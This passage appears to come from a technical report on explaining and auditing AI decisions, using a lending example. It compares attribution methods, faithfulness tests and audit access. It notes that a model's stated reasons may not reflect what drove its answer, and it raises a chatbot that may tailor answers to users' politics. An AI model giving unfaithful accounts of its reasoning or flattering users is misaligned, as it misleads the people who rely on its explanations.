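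Training takes 20,000 queries to the target and about 30 hours on two modest graphics processors, with no further queries afterwards. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so the two methods have used the same number of queries after

20,000 / 1,000 = 20 prompts.

That break-even point depends on a version of LIME that makes many queries. The prompts average about 15 sentences. At MExGen's rate of five to ten queries per sentence, LIME would take 75 to 150 queries, and the break-even point would be between 133 and 267 prompts. Occlusion without repeats takes 16 queries, which raises the break-even point to 1,250 prompts. Repeating each query 20 times to reduce noise lowers it to 63.

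The saving also comes with some loss of accuracy. Rezaee and colleagues tested explanations of short biographies that a model had written from a list of facts. They kept only the selected facts and measured, from 0 to 1, how strongly the new biography implied the original sentence. They then repeated the measurement with the selected facts removed and subtracted the second score from the first, so higher values are better.

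| Source of the explanation | Llama 3.1 8B as target | Gemma 2 9B as target |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with a black-box score | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Trained explainer | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The target's own scores | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The trained explainer came close to LIME on this measure, but LIME led by much more on two others, which used sentence similarity and token probabilities. With Llama as the target, for example, LIME scored 0.301 on similarity and the explainer scored 0.023. Rezaee and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to LIME's bias toward text with the same wording, but the explainer's accuracy still depends on the measure used.

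A more basic limit is that the proxy learns from text that appears together. In one test, it had to distinguish a prompt sentence that logically supported a reply from another sentence on the same topic, and it succeeded 95.4% of the time. Because another language model wrote the test cases, this result shows that the proxy recognizes logical support, not that the target used the supporting sentence. If the lender's chatbot refused applicants because of their postcode but cited income in its letters, the explainer could match a letter to the prompt sentence about income.

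The explainer is also specific to one task. Rezaee and colleagues trained separate versions for answering general questions and writing biographies, which accept at most 20 and 24 sentences respectively. A user with long documents or many kinds of prompt would need a larger system and more training data.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The least demanding black-box method is to prompt the model to explain its answer. This takes one extra query, or none if the reply already includes reasons, and requires no software or training. The explanation can also describe how two facts combined to affect the answer, which a list of scores cannot do.

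The objection is that the explanation comes from the process the user wants to check. A model asked about an earlier letter generates new text from the application, the letter and the question, and that text need not describe the computation that produced the letter. Reasoning generated before the answer can affect the answer, but the answer can also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

Two studies have measured how well such explanations predict a model's behavior. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the parts of a news article, showed a model its own summary, and asked it to list the parts that mattered most. They then removed the listed parts and measured how much the summary changed.

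| Model and articles | Score used | MExGen's version of LIME | Occlusion | The model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3, XSUM | Log Prob | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite 3.3, XSUM | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Granite 3.3, CNN/Daily Mail | Log Prob | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| Granite 3.3, CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
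| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

MExGen's version of LIME did better in every row, but its lead varied widely. DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, matched occlusion on the CNN/Daily Mail articles. The comparison also favors MExGen, because the score used to judge the results was also used to produce MExGen's explanations, while the model's ranking could not be optimized for it.

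The results from Rezaee and colleagues are also mixed. They state that their explainer outscores the targets' own explanations, and it does in five of six comparisons. The exception is Gemma in the biography table above, where the model's own explanations scored highest, at 0.289, ahead of LIME.

The table also allows a check on whether a model can explain its own replies better than other models can. Llama scored 0.066 when explaining biographies it had written, while Gemini scored 0.120 and Gemma 0.083 on the same biographies with access only to the text. The text alone was apparently enough to outdo Llama's own explanations. Gemma, however, explained its own biographies better than any other model did. This single result could reflect some information Gemma has about its own behavior, or just a tendency to select facts in a way that suits this measure. Gemma's lead disappeared when the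 measure was sentence similarity.

All four target models in these two tests are small or date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models. The tasks were also easy to explain from the text alone, since a summary or biography usually repeats the facts it draws on. A loan decision is harder to explain this way, because a letter can cite income whether or not income decided the case.

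Stated reasons are still useful as a list of things to test. If the chatbot says that income decided the application, the user can generate 20 letters with the income sentence and 20 without it. If the approval rate does not change, the stated reason is doubtful, although another sentence may have carried the same information. This takes 40 queries, far fewer than a full LIME explanation with repeats. The user would still miss a factor that the chatbot never mentioned, such as the postcode, so deleting every sentence in turn is worthwhile for a short application.

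## Does deeper access give more faithful explanations?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the target model's output depends on. Published comparisons of feature-attribution methods do not show that methods using gradients, activations or weights are more faithful than methods that only query the model, even though these internals come from the model's own computation. Faithfulness often varies more among methods with the same access than between the best black-box method and the best white-box one, and the ranking changes with the test.

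### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody has a list of correct attribution scores for a large network, so the tests are indirect. Three are common:

- A removal test hides the highest-ranked features and measures how far the output falls. A bigger fall is better.
- A keep-only test hides everything except the highest-ranked features and measures how much of the output remains.
- A weight-randomization test replaces the model's weights with random numbers and explains the same input again. If the explanation barely changes, it does not reflect what the model learned in training.

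For the loan applicant with A = B = C = 1, resetting A lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40, while resetting C leaves it unchanged. Keeping only A gives 0.50, and keeping only C gives 0.30, the same as the reference applicant's score. An explanation that ranks A above C therefore does better on both tests.

The two tests can also give different results. If the lender reveals only the decision and approves scores of 0.40 or more, removing any single entry never changes the decision, so the removal test does not distinguish A from C. Keeping only one entry does distinguish them, because A alone is enough for approval and C alone is not.

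The weight randomization test requires the weights, so outsiders cannot run it. It can expose a bad explanation, but passing it does not confirm a good one, because random scores would also pass simply by changing every time. A very noisy method has the same advantage.

Some researchers compare explanations with human judgments instead. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* how this can mislead. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about short texts, then deleted the questions. The model still gave its original answer 64% of the time. An explanation that gave the question little weight could look absurd to a person and still be faithful to this model.

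### Why a test can favor one method

A removal test is a way of scoring features. If it removes one word at a time, it does the same calculation as occlusion, so occlusion is bound to do well on it.

Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem using three methods that explain a classifier of film-review sentences. All three work from the classifier's outputs, so they have the same access to the model. Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that a language model predicts are likely in that position. HEDGE replaces the surrounding words with padding. The researchers then varied how the test altered the sentences. Higher scores are better in every row.

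| How the test alters the sentence | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the top-ranked words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads out the low-ranked words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each of the three methods scores best on the test that alters text the same way the method does, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing which row to report.

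On some faithfulness tests, a method that never uses the target model can even outscore one that does. Rezaee and colleagues included a simple baseline that looks for facts in the prompt whose wording resembles the output sentence. When they measured faithfulness by the probability of the original tokens, this baseline scored 0.725 on Llama 3.1 8B and text-only LIME scored 0.421. When they measured whether the new text implied the original sentence, the baseline scored 0.060 and LIME scored 0.131. They consider token-level tests circular for methods that use token probabilities or attention, and they use only the second measure to compare levels of access.

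The size of the scores can also affect the results. Some tests for language models keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more text. On film reviews, Huang and Chan found that random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while the gradient methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores beat those methods on the keep-only version of the test, with 0.132 against at most 0.091. Huang and Chan's own measures rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. Random scores still did well, as the earlier results for Grad-ELLM showed, so unequal amounts of text were not the only problem.

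### Comparisons that span levels of access

Jethani and colleagues compared black-box and white-box methods on 1,000 pictures per dataset in 2021. The target was a ResNet-50 image classifier, and each explanation ranked a grid of 14 by 14 patches. The researchers removed or restored the patches in order of importance and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same as the target's original prediction. They summarized each curve by the area under it (AUC). Exclusion AUC comes from removing the top patches, so lower is better. Inclusion AUC comes from keeping them, so higher is better. These are the results for Imagenette:

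| Method | Access | Exclusion AUC | Inclusion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | Black-box | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | White-box | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | Black-box | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| KernelSHAP with a surrogate | Black-box | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| KernelSHAP | Black-box | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| DeepSHAP (approximates Shapley values in neural networks) | White-box | 0.69 | 0.74 |
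| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The Exclusion AUC scores of black-box methods (0.51 to 0.68) and white-box methods (0.52 to 0.72) overlap almost completely. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad both use gradients, yet their scores differ by 0.20, while the confidence intervals of FastSHAP and Grad-CAM overlap.

The choice of test can reverse a comparison. KernelSHAP is much worse than Grad-CAM when the top patches are removed but slightly better when only the top patches remain. The two versions of KernelSHAP have the same access and differ only in how they remove features. One sets hidden patches to zero, and the other uses a surrogate trained to handle missing patches. Switching to the surrogate improved Exclusion AUC, where lower is better, from 0.68 to 0.61 on Imagenette and from 0.64 to 0.54 on CIFAR-10.

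That improvement may be partly due to how the methods were tested. Jethani and colleagues ran the partly hidden pictures through a separate evaluation model instead of the target. They trained this model to reproduce the target's outputs from such pictures, in almost the same way as they had trained FastSHAP's surrogate. This avoids judging methods by the target's outputs on strange inputs, but it probably helps methods that use the surrogate. The gradient methods may have been at a further disadvantage because the researchers had to add up those methods' pixel scores within each patch.

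For language models, the biography test from Rezaee and colleagues covers all three levels of access. It measures how much better the selected facts preserve an output sentence than the remaining facts do. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps were:

| Method | What it used | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Token probabilities | 0.149 |
| LIME | Text only | 0.131 |
| Occlusion of whole sentences | Token probabilities | 0.123 |
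| Trained explainer | Text only | 0.108 |

The two LIME rows are close to a controlled experiment, because the method stays the same while the access changes. Token probabilities improved the result by 0.018, a small gain compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.011). Occlusion also used token probabilities but scored below text-only LIME.

Methods with deeper access to the model did not always score better. On Gemma 2 9B, two of the methods that use attention or gradients scored 0.084 and 0.160, while text-only LIME scored 0.250 and the trained explainer 0.228. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the test keeps every sentence with a positive score, so the methods select different amounts of text. The white-box methods also scored each sentence by summing over its tokens, which can add noise.

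The 2026 comparison by Huang and Chan tests gradient methods and Value Zeroing, which blanks out tokens inside the model and measures the effect. Both need access to the model's internals. On the keep-only measure, averaged over five datasets for Llama, Value Zeroing scored 0.221, the established gradient methods scored 0.328 to 0.339, and random scores reached 0.379. The order changed with the model and the task. On film reviews with Mistral, random scores got only 0.293, while four of the five established gradient methods scored above 0.40. The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP, so it cannot show whether gradient methods are more faithful than methods that only query the model.

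### How often methods disagree

If faithfulness came mainly from access, methods with the same access should give similar answers. They often do not.

Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the same study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

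Rezaee and colleagues checked how often one method's top sentence was among another method's highest-scoring ones. LIME with token probabilities agreed with sentence occlusion 76% of the time, and both methods remove sentences and measure the change in the same probabilities. Two gradient methods, GradientSHAP and input times gradient, agreed only 26% to 28% of the time, although both need the same access. Input times gradient uses the gradient at the input, while GradientSHAP uses gradients at points between a reference input and the input.

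### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a reason for such patterns. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model g to the target f near an input x₀:

g* = the g that minimizes E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, E is the average over those changes, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. The methods differ only in which changes they use and whether they match the target's outputs or its slopes.

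| Method | Access | Inputs it considers | What it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | White-box | Points extremely close to x₀ | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | x₀ plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Black-box | x₀ plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | White-box | The end of the line from zero to x₀ | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | The whole line from zero to x₀ | Slopes |
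| LIME | Black-box | x₀ with random features set to zero, weighted toward small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Black-box | x₀ with random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Black-box | x₀ with features set to zero one at a time | Outputs |

SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise instead of switching features off, use the same inputs. SmoothGrad uses the model's gradients, which requires access to its internals, while C-LIME estimates them by querying the model. Earlier work cited by Han and colleagues proved that the two methods converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows.

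The lender's formula shows what each choice gives up. Each explanation below is a linear formula for the score in which C has no effect.

| Formula | Methods that give its coefficients | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's own | – | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 + 0.40A + 0.30B | Occlusion, gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 + 0.30A + 0.20B | KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
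| 0.25 + 0.30A + 0.20B | Linear fit with equal weights | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The first explanation is exact unless the applicant loses both A and B, when it is wrong by 0.20. The second is exact only when the applicant keeps both or loses both, and the third is wrong by 0.05 in every case. Each of the first two explanations can come from either a black-box method or a white-box one.

Han and colleagues generalize this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However accurate a linear explanation is in one neighborhood, its worst error in some other neighborhood is at least d. For the eight versions of the lending form, d is 0.05, so every linear explanation is off by at least 0.05 on at least one version. If the target is itself linear, d is zero, and a linear explanation can be exact for every input.

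The methods also measure effects on different scales. For the model f = 2x and an input of 3, plain gradients return 2, the effect of one more unit. Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and occlusion return 6, the effect of having 3 instead of 0. Han and colleagues recommend the first kind of method for continuous data because it recovers the model's coefficient. That is the right choice for someone considering a small change, but a borrower who wants to know what their income added compared with no income needs the second kind.

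They tested the theory on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. To see how well each method identified unimportant features, they altered the ones it ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. When they added random noise instead, the best were SmoothGrad and plain gradients. The first group includes both black-box methods and methods that need the model's gradients, and they all gave similar explanations.

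Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and some other methods do not fit the framework, so it cannot explain why Grad-CAM did so well on Imagenette.

### What attribution scores cannot tell a user

Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods cannot be relied on to answer this. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

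- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The feature can take any value in an open interval that contains the whole neighborhood of interest, from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. The reference inputs have some probability of falling inside that interval but outside the neighborhood.
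- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include every function that behaves in the way under consideration within the neighborhood and is made of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition for piecewise-linear behavior.

Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviors apart, such as an output that rises with income and one that falls. The user sees only the attribution scores. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognizing each behavior correctly, taking the worst case over all models that show it. The theorem says that

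specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin.

Two models with income as their only feature show why. The reference is an average applicant with an income of 0, and the applicant being explained has an income of 0.8. In the first model, the score rises steadily from 0.30 at the reference to 0.80 at the applicant's income, and keeps rising. In the second, it rises from 0.30 to 1.00 at an income of 0.6, then falls to 0.80 at the applicant's income, and keeps falling. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference between the two applicants' scores, so KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients both give 0.50 for either model, even though more income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

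A plain gradient would distinguish the models, with slopes of 0.625 and −1. So would one more query at an income of 0.9, where the first model returns 0.86 and the second returns 0.70.

The theorem concerns what a user can conclude from the scores alone, without knowing more about the model. It does not imply that Shapley values are miscalculated or that all explanations are useless, and it does not apply to linear models or to yes-or-no entries like those on the lending form. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a case where it matters in practice, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that a zero score does not support that conclusion.

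Worst cases might be rare in practice, so they also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. The two tasks were to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether small changes to a feature affected the output much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing.

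In these tasks too, a method's level of access did not predict how well it did. LIME, which needs only queries, did well, as did the gradient methods, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients did badly. The methods that did better rely on the model's behavior near the input, which is what both tasks were about. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also depend on its behavior at a distant reference. Replacing Integrated Gradients' all-zero reference with the minimum value of each feature generally improved its results, but often not enough to beat guessing.

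Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly about the change of interest. Suppose that changing a feature by one unit can change the output by at most L. To check whether changes of up to δ can move the output by ε, the user queries n random values in that range. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels.

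*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation adds to what the user already knows from the prediction. If the model could be almost anything, common explanations add nothing. They become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. Deeper access can help indirectly, because a user who can see that the model is a short decision tree does not have to assume that it is simple.

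### Access compared with the question and the reference

For feature attribution, the question and the reference input explain more of the measured differences than access does. In the lending example, replacing KernelSHAP, which uses queries, with Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients, leaves A's score at 0.30. Keeping KernelSHAP but choosing a reference applicant with A = 1 reduces the score to 0.

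Access has a larger effect on which questions a user can practically ask than on how faithful the explanations are. One backward pass gives the gradient for every input value in a color image, while a user without access to the model's internals would need more than 150,000 queries to estimate it. Questions about neurons or attention heads cannot be answered from outputs alone. Even with full access, a user must choose between methods that answer different questions. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to Matryoshka attribution, partly because its user defines the task and the method optimizes for it directly. A user who can only query the model can follow the same principle by deciding which change matters and testing it on the target model.

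## Can an auditor rely on explanations supplied by the model's owner?

An explanation depends heavily on the question it answers and the reference input it uses, so whoever chooses them can influence the result. When an applicant disputes a loan refusal, the lender usually chooses both, and it wants its decision to stand. An auditor can treat the lender's explanation as a claim to test, but not as evidence that the decision was fair.

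Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make this case in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They consider post-hoc explanations useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. Their argument concerns disputes, and it has four steps:

1. The owner and the person affected have opposed interests. A bank that expects a customer to use an explanation against it has a reason to supply one that is hard to contest.
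2. A complicated model has no single true reason for its output. Several explanations fit the same decision, and no test can pick out the correct one.
3. The owner chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the exact form of the model. Each choice can change the explanation.
4. The owner can therefore pick a defensible explanation that suits it, and the person who receives it cannot show that it is wrong. The explanation cannot settle the dispute.

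The owner does not have to lie at any step. The first step is weaker when the two sides expect to deal with each other again, because a misleading explanation could then damage the owner's credibility, but a borrower usually gets only one explanation.

### How much choice the owner has

Bordt and colleagues tested each of the owner's choices, mostly on small public datasets. To test the choice of method, they trained a boosted-tree model to predict from 12 census features whether a person earned more than $50,000, which it did with 87% accuracy. They then explained one prediction with four methods. TreeSHAP gave age a high score, while a method based on counterfactuals gave capital gains the highest. The researchers acknowledge that the methods measure different things, but an owner can choose which to report.

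Counterfactuals leave the owner even more choice. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a single model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression, although the two models had similar accuracy (76% and 74%).

SHAP scores can depend on the form of the model even when the predictions match. A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions of diabetes progression, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP scores of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels, which had 36% accuracy.

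In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, almost all the attribution moved from one feature to another when the reference data included only a person's own group instead of everyone.

These results are mostly examples of individual predictions. They show that an owner can choose among explanations, but not how often that choice is enough to hide a particular factor. Bordt and colleagues also cite researchers who built models whose explanations look harmless to an examiner.

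### The lender's choice of reference

As the lending example has already shown, a different reference applicant is enough to reduce A's score to 0. The table gives the exact Shapley values for the applicant with A = B = C = 1 and four possible references:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Difference to explain | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0, C = 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
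| A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every figure in the table is correct, and each row adds up to the difference it explains. If the law barred the lender from using A, the lender could choose the second row and correctly report that A contributed nothing to the difference, even though the applicant's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.40 without A.

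The choice of reference matters more to an applicant the lender refuses. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more, and an applicant with A = 0 and B = C = 1 scores 0.40. This is 0.10 higher than a reference of all zeros, entirely because of B, so A gets 0 and the comparison doesn't explain the refusal. A comparison with an approved applicant who has A = B = C = 1 does explain it, because the refused applicant scores 0.40 lower, entirely because of A.

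C gets 0 in all of these comparisons, so the lender cannot give it some of the credit just by choosing among them. The lender would also have to change the method, for instance by using conditional removal when A and C usually match.

### Fixing the method in advance

One safeguard is to fix the method, its settings and the reference data before anyone knows which decisions people will dispute. If the lender had to compare every refused applicant with the same approved applicant, it could not switch to the all-zero reference when that looked better.

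The rule has to be precise enough to single out one explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender that refuses a woman's loan application. The lender tells her that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It does not mention that she would also have succeeded if she were a man, even though that explanation changes only one feature and the lender says it prefers explanations that change fewer.

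They then simulated an owner who avoids counterfactuals that change sex, marital status or family relationship, and an auditor who has the owner's code and stated rule. When the stated rule was to report the counterfactual closest to the original input, the auditor could see that some reported counterfactuals were not the closest. When the rule was to change as few features as possible, many counterfactuals tied. The auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and eight in the first 100.

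If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, a random sample of 10 would miss them all 43% of the time. The auditor would need to sample 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Even if the explanation method is fixed, the owner can still choose the model. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used four datasets on credit, income and criminal justice to look for models whose error was within 1% of a reference model's. Depending on the dataset, 4.6% to 48.5% of people had their decision reversed by at least one such model. Requiring the models to match on several measures of performance reduced the range to 3.4% to 35.0%.

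Chou and colleagues recommend registering the whole analysis plan in advance for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. For models that change often, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that a dispute concerns the version that made the decision. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and found no setting that requires registration in advance.

### Letting the auditor compute the explanation

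An auditor who can query the model can choose the method, settings and reference instead of leaving those choices to the owner. For the refused applicant, a single query with A changed to 1 returns 0.80, which shows that changing A alone would reverse the decision.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with query access should ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner has chosen. They accept that such tests may resemble explanation methods, but consider it more important that the examiner designs and runs them.

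This is a good reason to set aside the owner's explanations, but not the ones the auditor computes. An auditor cannot try every version of a long form, but can use KernelSHAP to choose which entries to examine and then confirm the result by changing those entries directly.

An auditor who works for the applicant also has an interest in the result, and could choose a reference that makes the lender look bad. Reporting results for several references makes it harder for either side to skew the explanation by choosing a favorable one.

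### Giving the auditor the model's structure

Ju and colleagues question why anyone should use attribution methods without looking inside the model. They argue that the known ways of deceiving these methods rely on a special structure in the model and fail when the examiner knows that structure.

They did not test how reliably an examiner would notice such a structure in a large network. An auditor who has the lending formula hardly needs attribution scores, but an auditor of a large network would still depend on explanation methods and tests.

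Knowing the structure also does not make one reference applicant correct and the others wrong. Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner with the source code and training data can check that the owner ran an explanation method properly, but has no standard for judging whether the explanation is correct. According to Chou and colleagues, code and training data would reveal that an owner had altered a finished model by hand. But without a plan registered in advance, the auditor could not tell that the owner had trained many acceptable models and kept the most convenient one.

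### Is it the model that made the decision?

All three replies fail if the auditor examines the wrong model, which can happen without deceit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reports that the algorithm behind a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook changed without notice during the study.

Suppose the lender uses its usual formula but gives the auditor a version with the weights of A and B swapped. At a threshold of 0.60, the two models make the same decision on all eight possible forms, so the auditor couldn't detect the swap by rerunning past applications if the lender had recorded only its decisions. If the lender had recorded scores, the auditor could detect it from the first applicant who had A but not B, because one formula gives 0.50 and the other 0.40.

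Logs are the most widely available evidence. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed services from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that all four companies keep request logs they can trace to a customer. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so a company that may face a dispute months later needs its own records. An auditor who relies on logs also has to trust whoever kept them.

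For language models, an auditor can compare replies statistically:

- *KBF* (2026) tests whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises, by comparing its replies with those from the developer's official service. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 17%.
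- *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the text that a service returns, but the auditor must have the weights of the advertised model.

An honest provider may run the advertised model with different settings. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers after permitted changes or fail to detect models derived from the advertised one. It proposes having the provider list the permitted set-ups, then testing whether any one of them fits all the evidence. These tests can help with a lender's private model only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy for comparison.

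Cryptography can offer stronger evidence without revealing the model's weights. An owner can publish a commitment, a short code that binds the owner to a specific set of weights, and then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model produced a certain output.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations. The system proves that the owner ran LIME correctly on the committed model, with settings the owner had also fixed. The customer contributes to the random numbers LIME uses, so the owner cannot keep drawing samples until the result looks good. A proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, but the neural networks in the test had only two layers of 16 units. The proof also does not show that the owner chose a suitable model or settings.

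Proofs take much longer for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights using an existing system. At that rate, proving 1,000 queries for a LIME explanation one after another would take four and a half days. In the paper's own method, the owner commits to the whole calculation, then reveals the activations and weights along one path through the network, which the auditor can check in about 12 milliseconds.

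Ansari found that none of the four suppliers offers zero-knowledge proofs, and estimates that they are five to ten years away for large models. Ansari estimates that certification by secure hardware of which model is running is two to three years away. The hardware exists, but none of the suppliers offers this certification through its model interface.

### What the owner should disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores. It also works as a list of what an owner should give an auditor. The right-hand column applies the checklist to the lender's explanation that uses A = 1 in the reference.

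| Item | What to disclose | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output explained | The scoring formula; the score, not the decision |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores for display | Entries A, B and C; none |
| 3 | The reference input or data | A = 1, B = C = 0 |
| 4 | How the method removes features | It replaces them with the reference values |
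| 5 | The path or combinations used | Every combination of applicant and reference values |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties hold | The scores add up to the difference of 0.30 |
| 7 | Approximations, random seeds and uncertainty | None; the calculation is exact |
| 8 | Whether the explanation changes when the model does | Result of a weight-randomization test |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness or stability | Result of a removal test |
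| 10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | A gets 0 because both applicants have it |

Items 3 and 10 would alert an auditor to the problem in this case. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the reference as a failure only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present the scores as the only correct ones. That standard is reasonable for a research paper, whose readers can repeat the analysis with another reference. A borrower usually cannot, so a lender should also explain why its reference suits the borrower's question.

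The checklist does not cover when the owner made these choices. For a dispute, the owner should add the date it fixed items 1 to 5, the model version in use on the day of the decision and a commitment to that version's weights. It should also disclose any other explanations it computed for the same case. An auditor has to take that list on trust because, as Hinns and colleagues point out, rerunning a disclosed procedure can confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but not that the owner tried nothing else.

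## What access do auditors get, and which methods does it allow?

Auditors need access to a model to verify its owner's claims independently, but researchers disagree about how much access they need. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than queries. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model, and that query access has its own advantages.

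### The dispute over black-box audits

The main objection to black-box audits is that a model has far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Suppose the lender's form has 30 yes-or-no entries, which allows about a billion possible applications, and the model automatically refuses anyone whose answers match one pattern in ten of those entries. A random application has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so 1,000 random queries have a 38% chance of never triggering the rule. If the pattern covers 20 entries, 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it. If the model is a decision tree, an auditor who can read the tree can find the rule in its branches.

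Querying a system also doesn't show which of its parts produced a result. If a lender's software rejects some applications with a simple filter before the model scores them, an outsider sees one decision and cannot tell whether the filter or the model made it.

Deeper access allows other kinds of tests. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can collect conversations in which it does not do this. An auditor with access to the activations can also test whether a classifier trained on them can tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence than the conversations that the chatbot will not tailor its answers. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also look for harmful abilities that the developer's training suppressed but did not remove.

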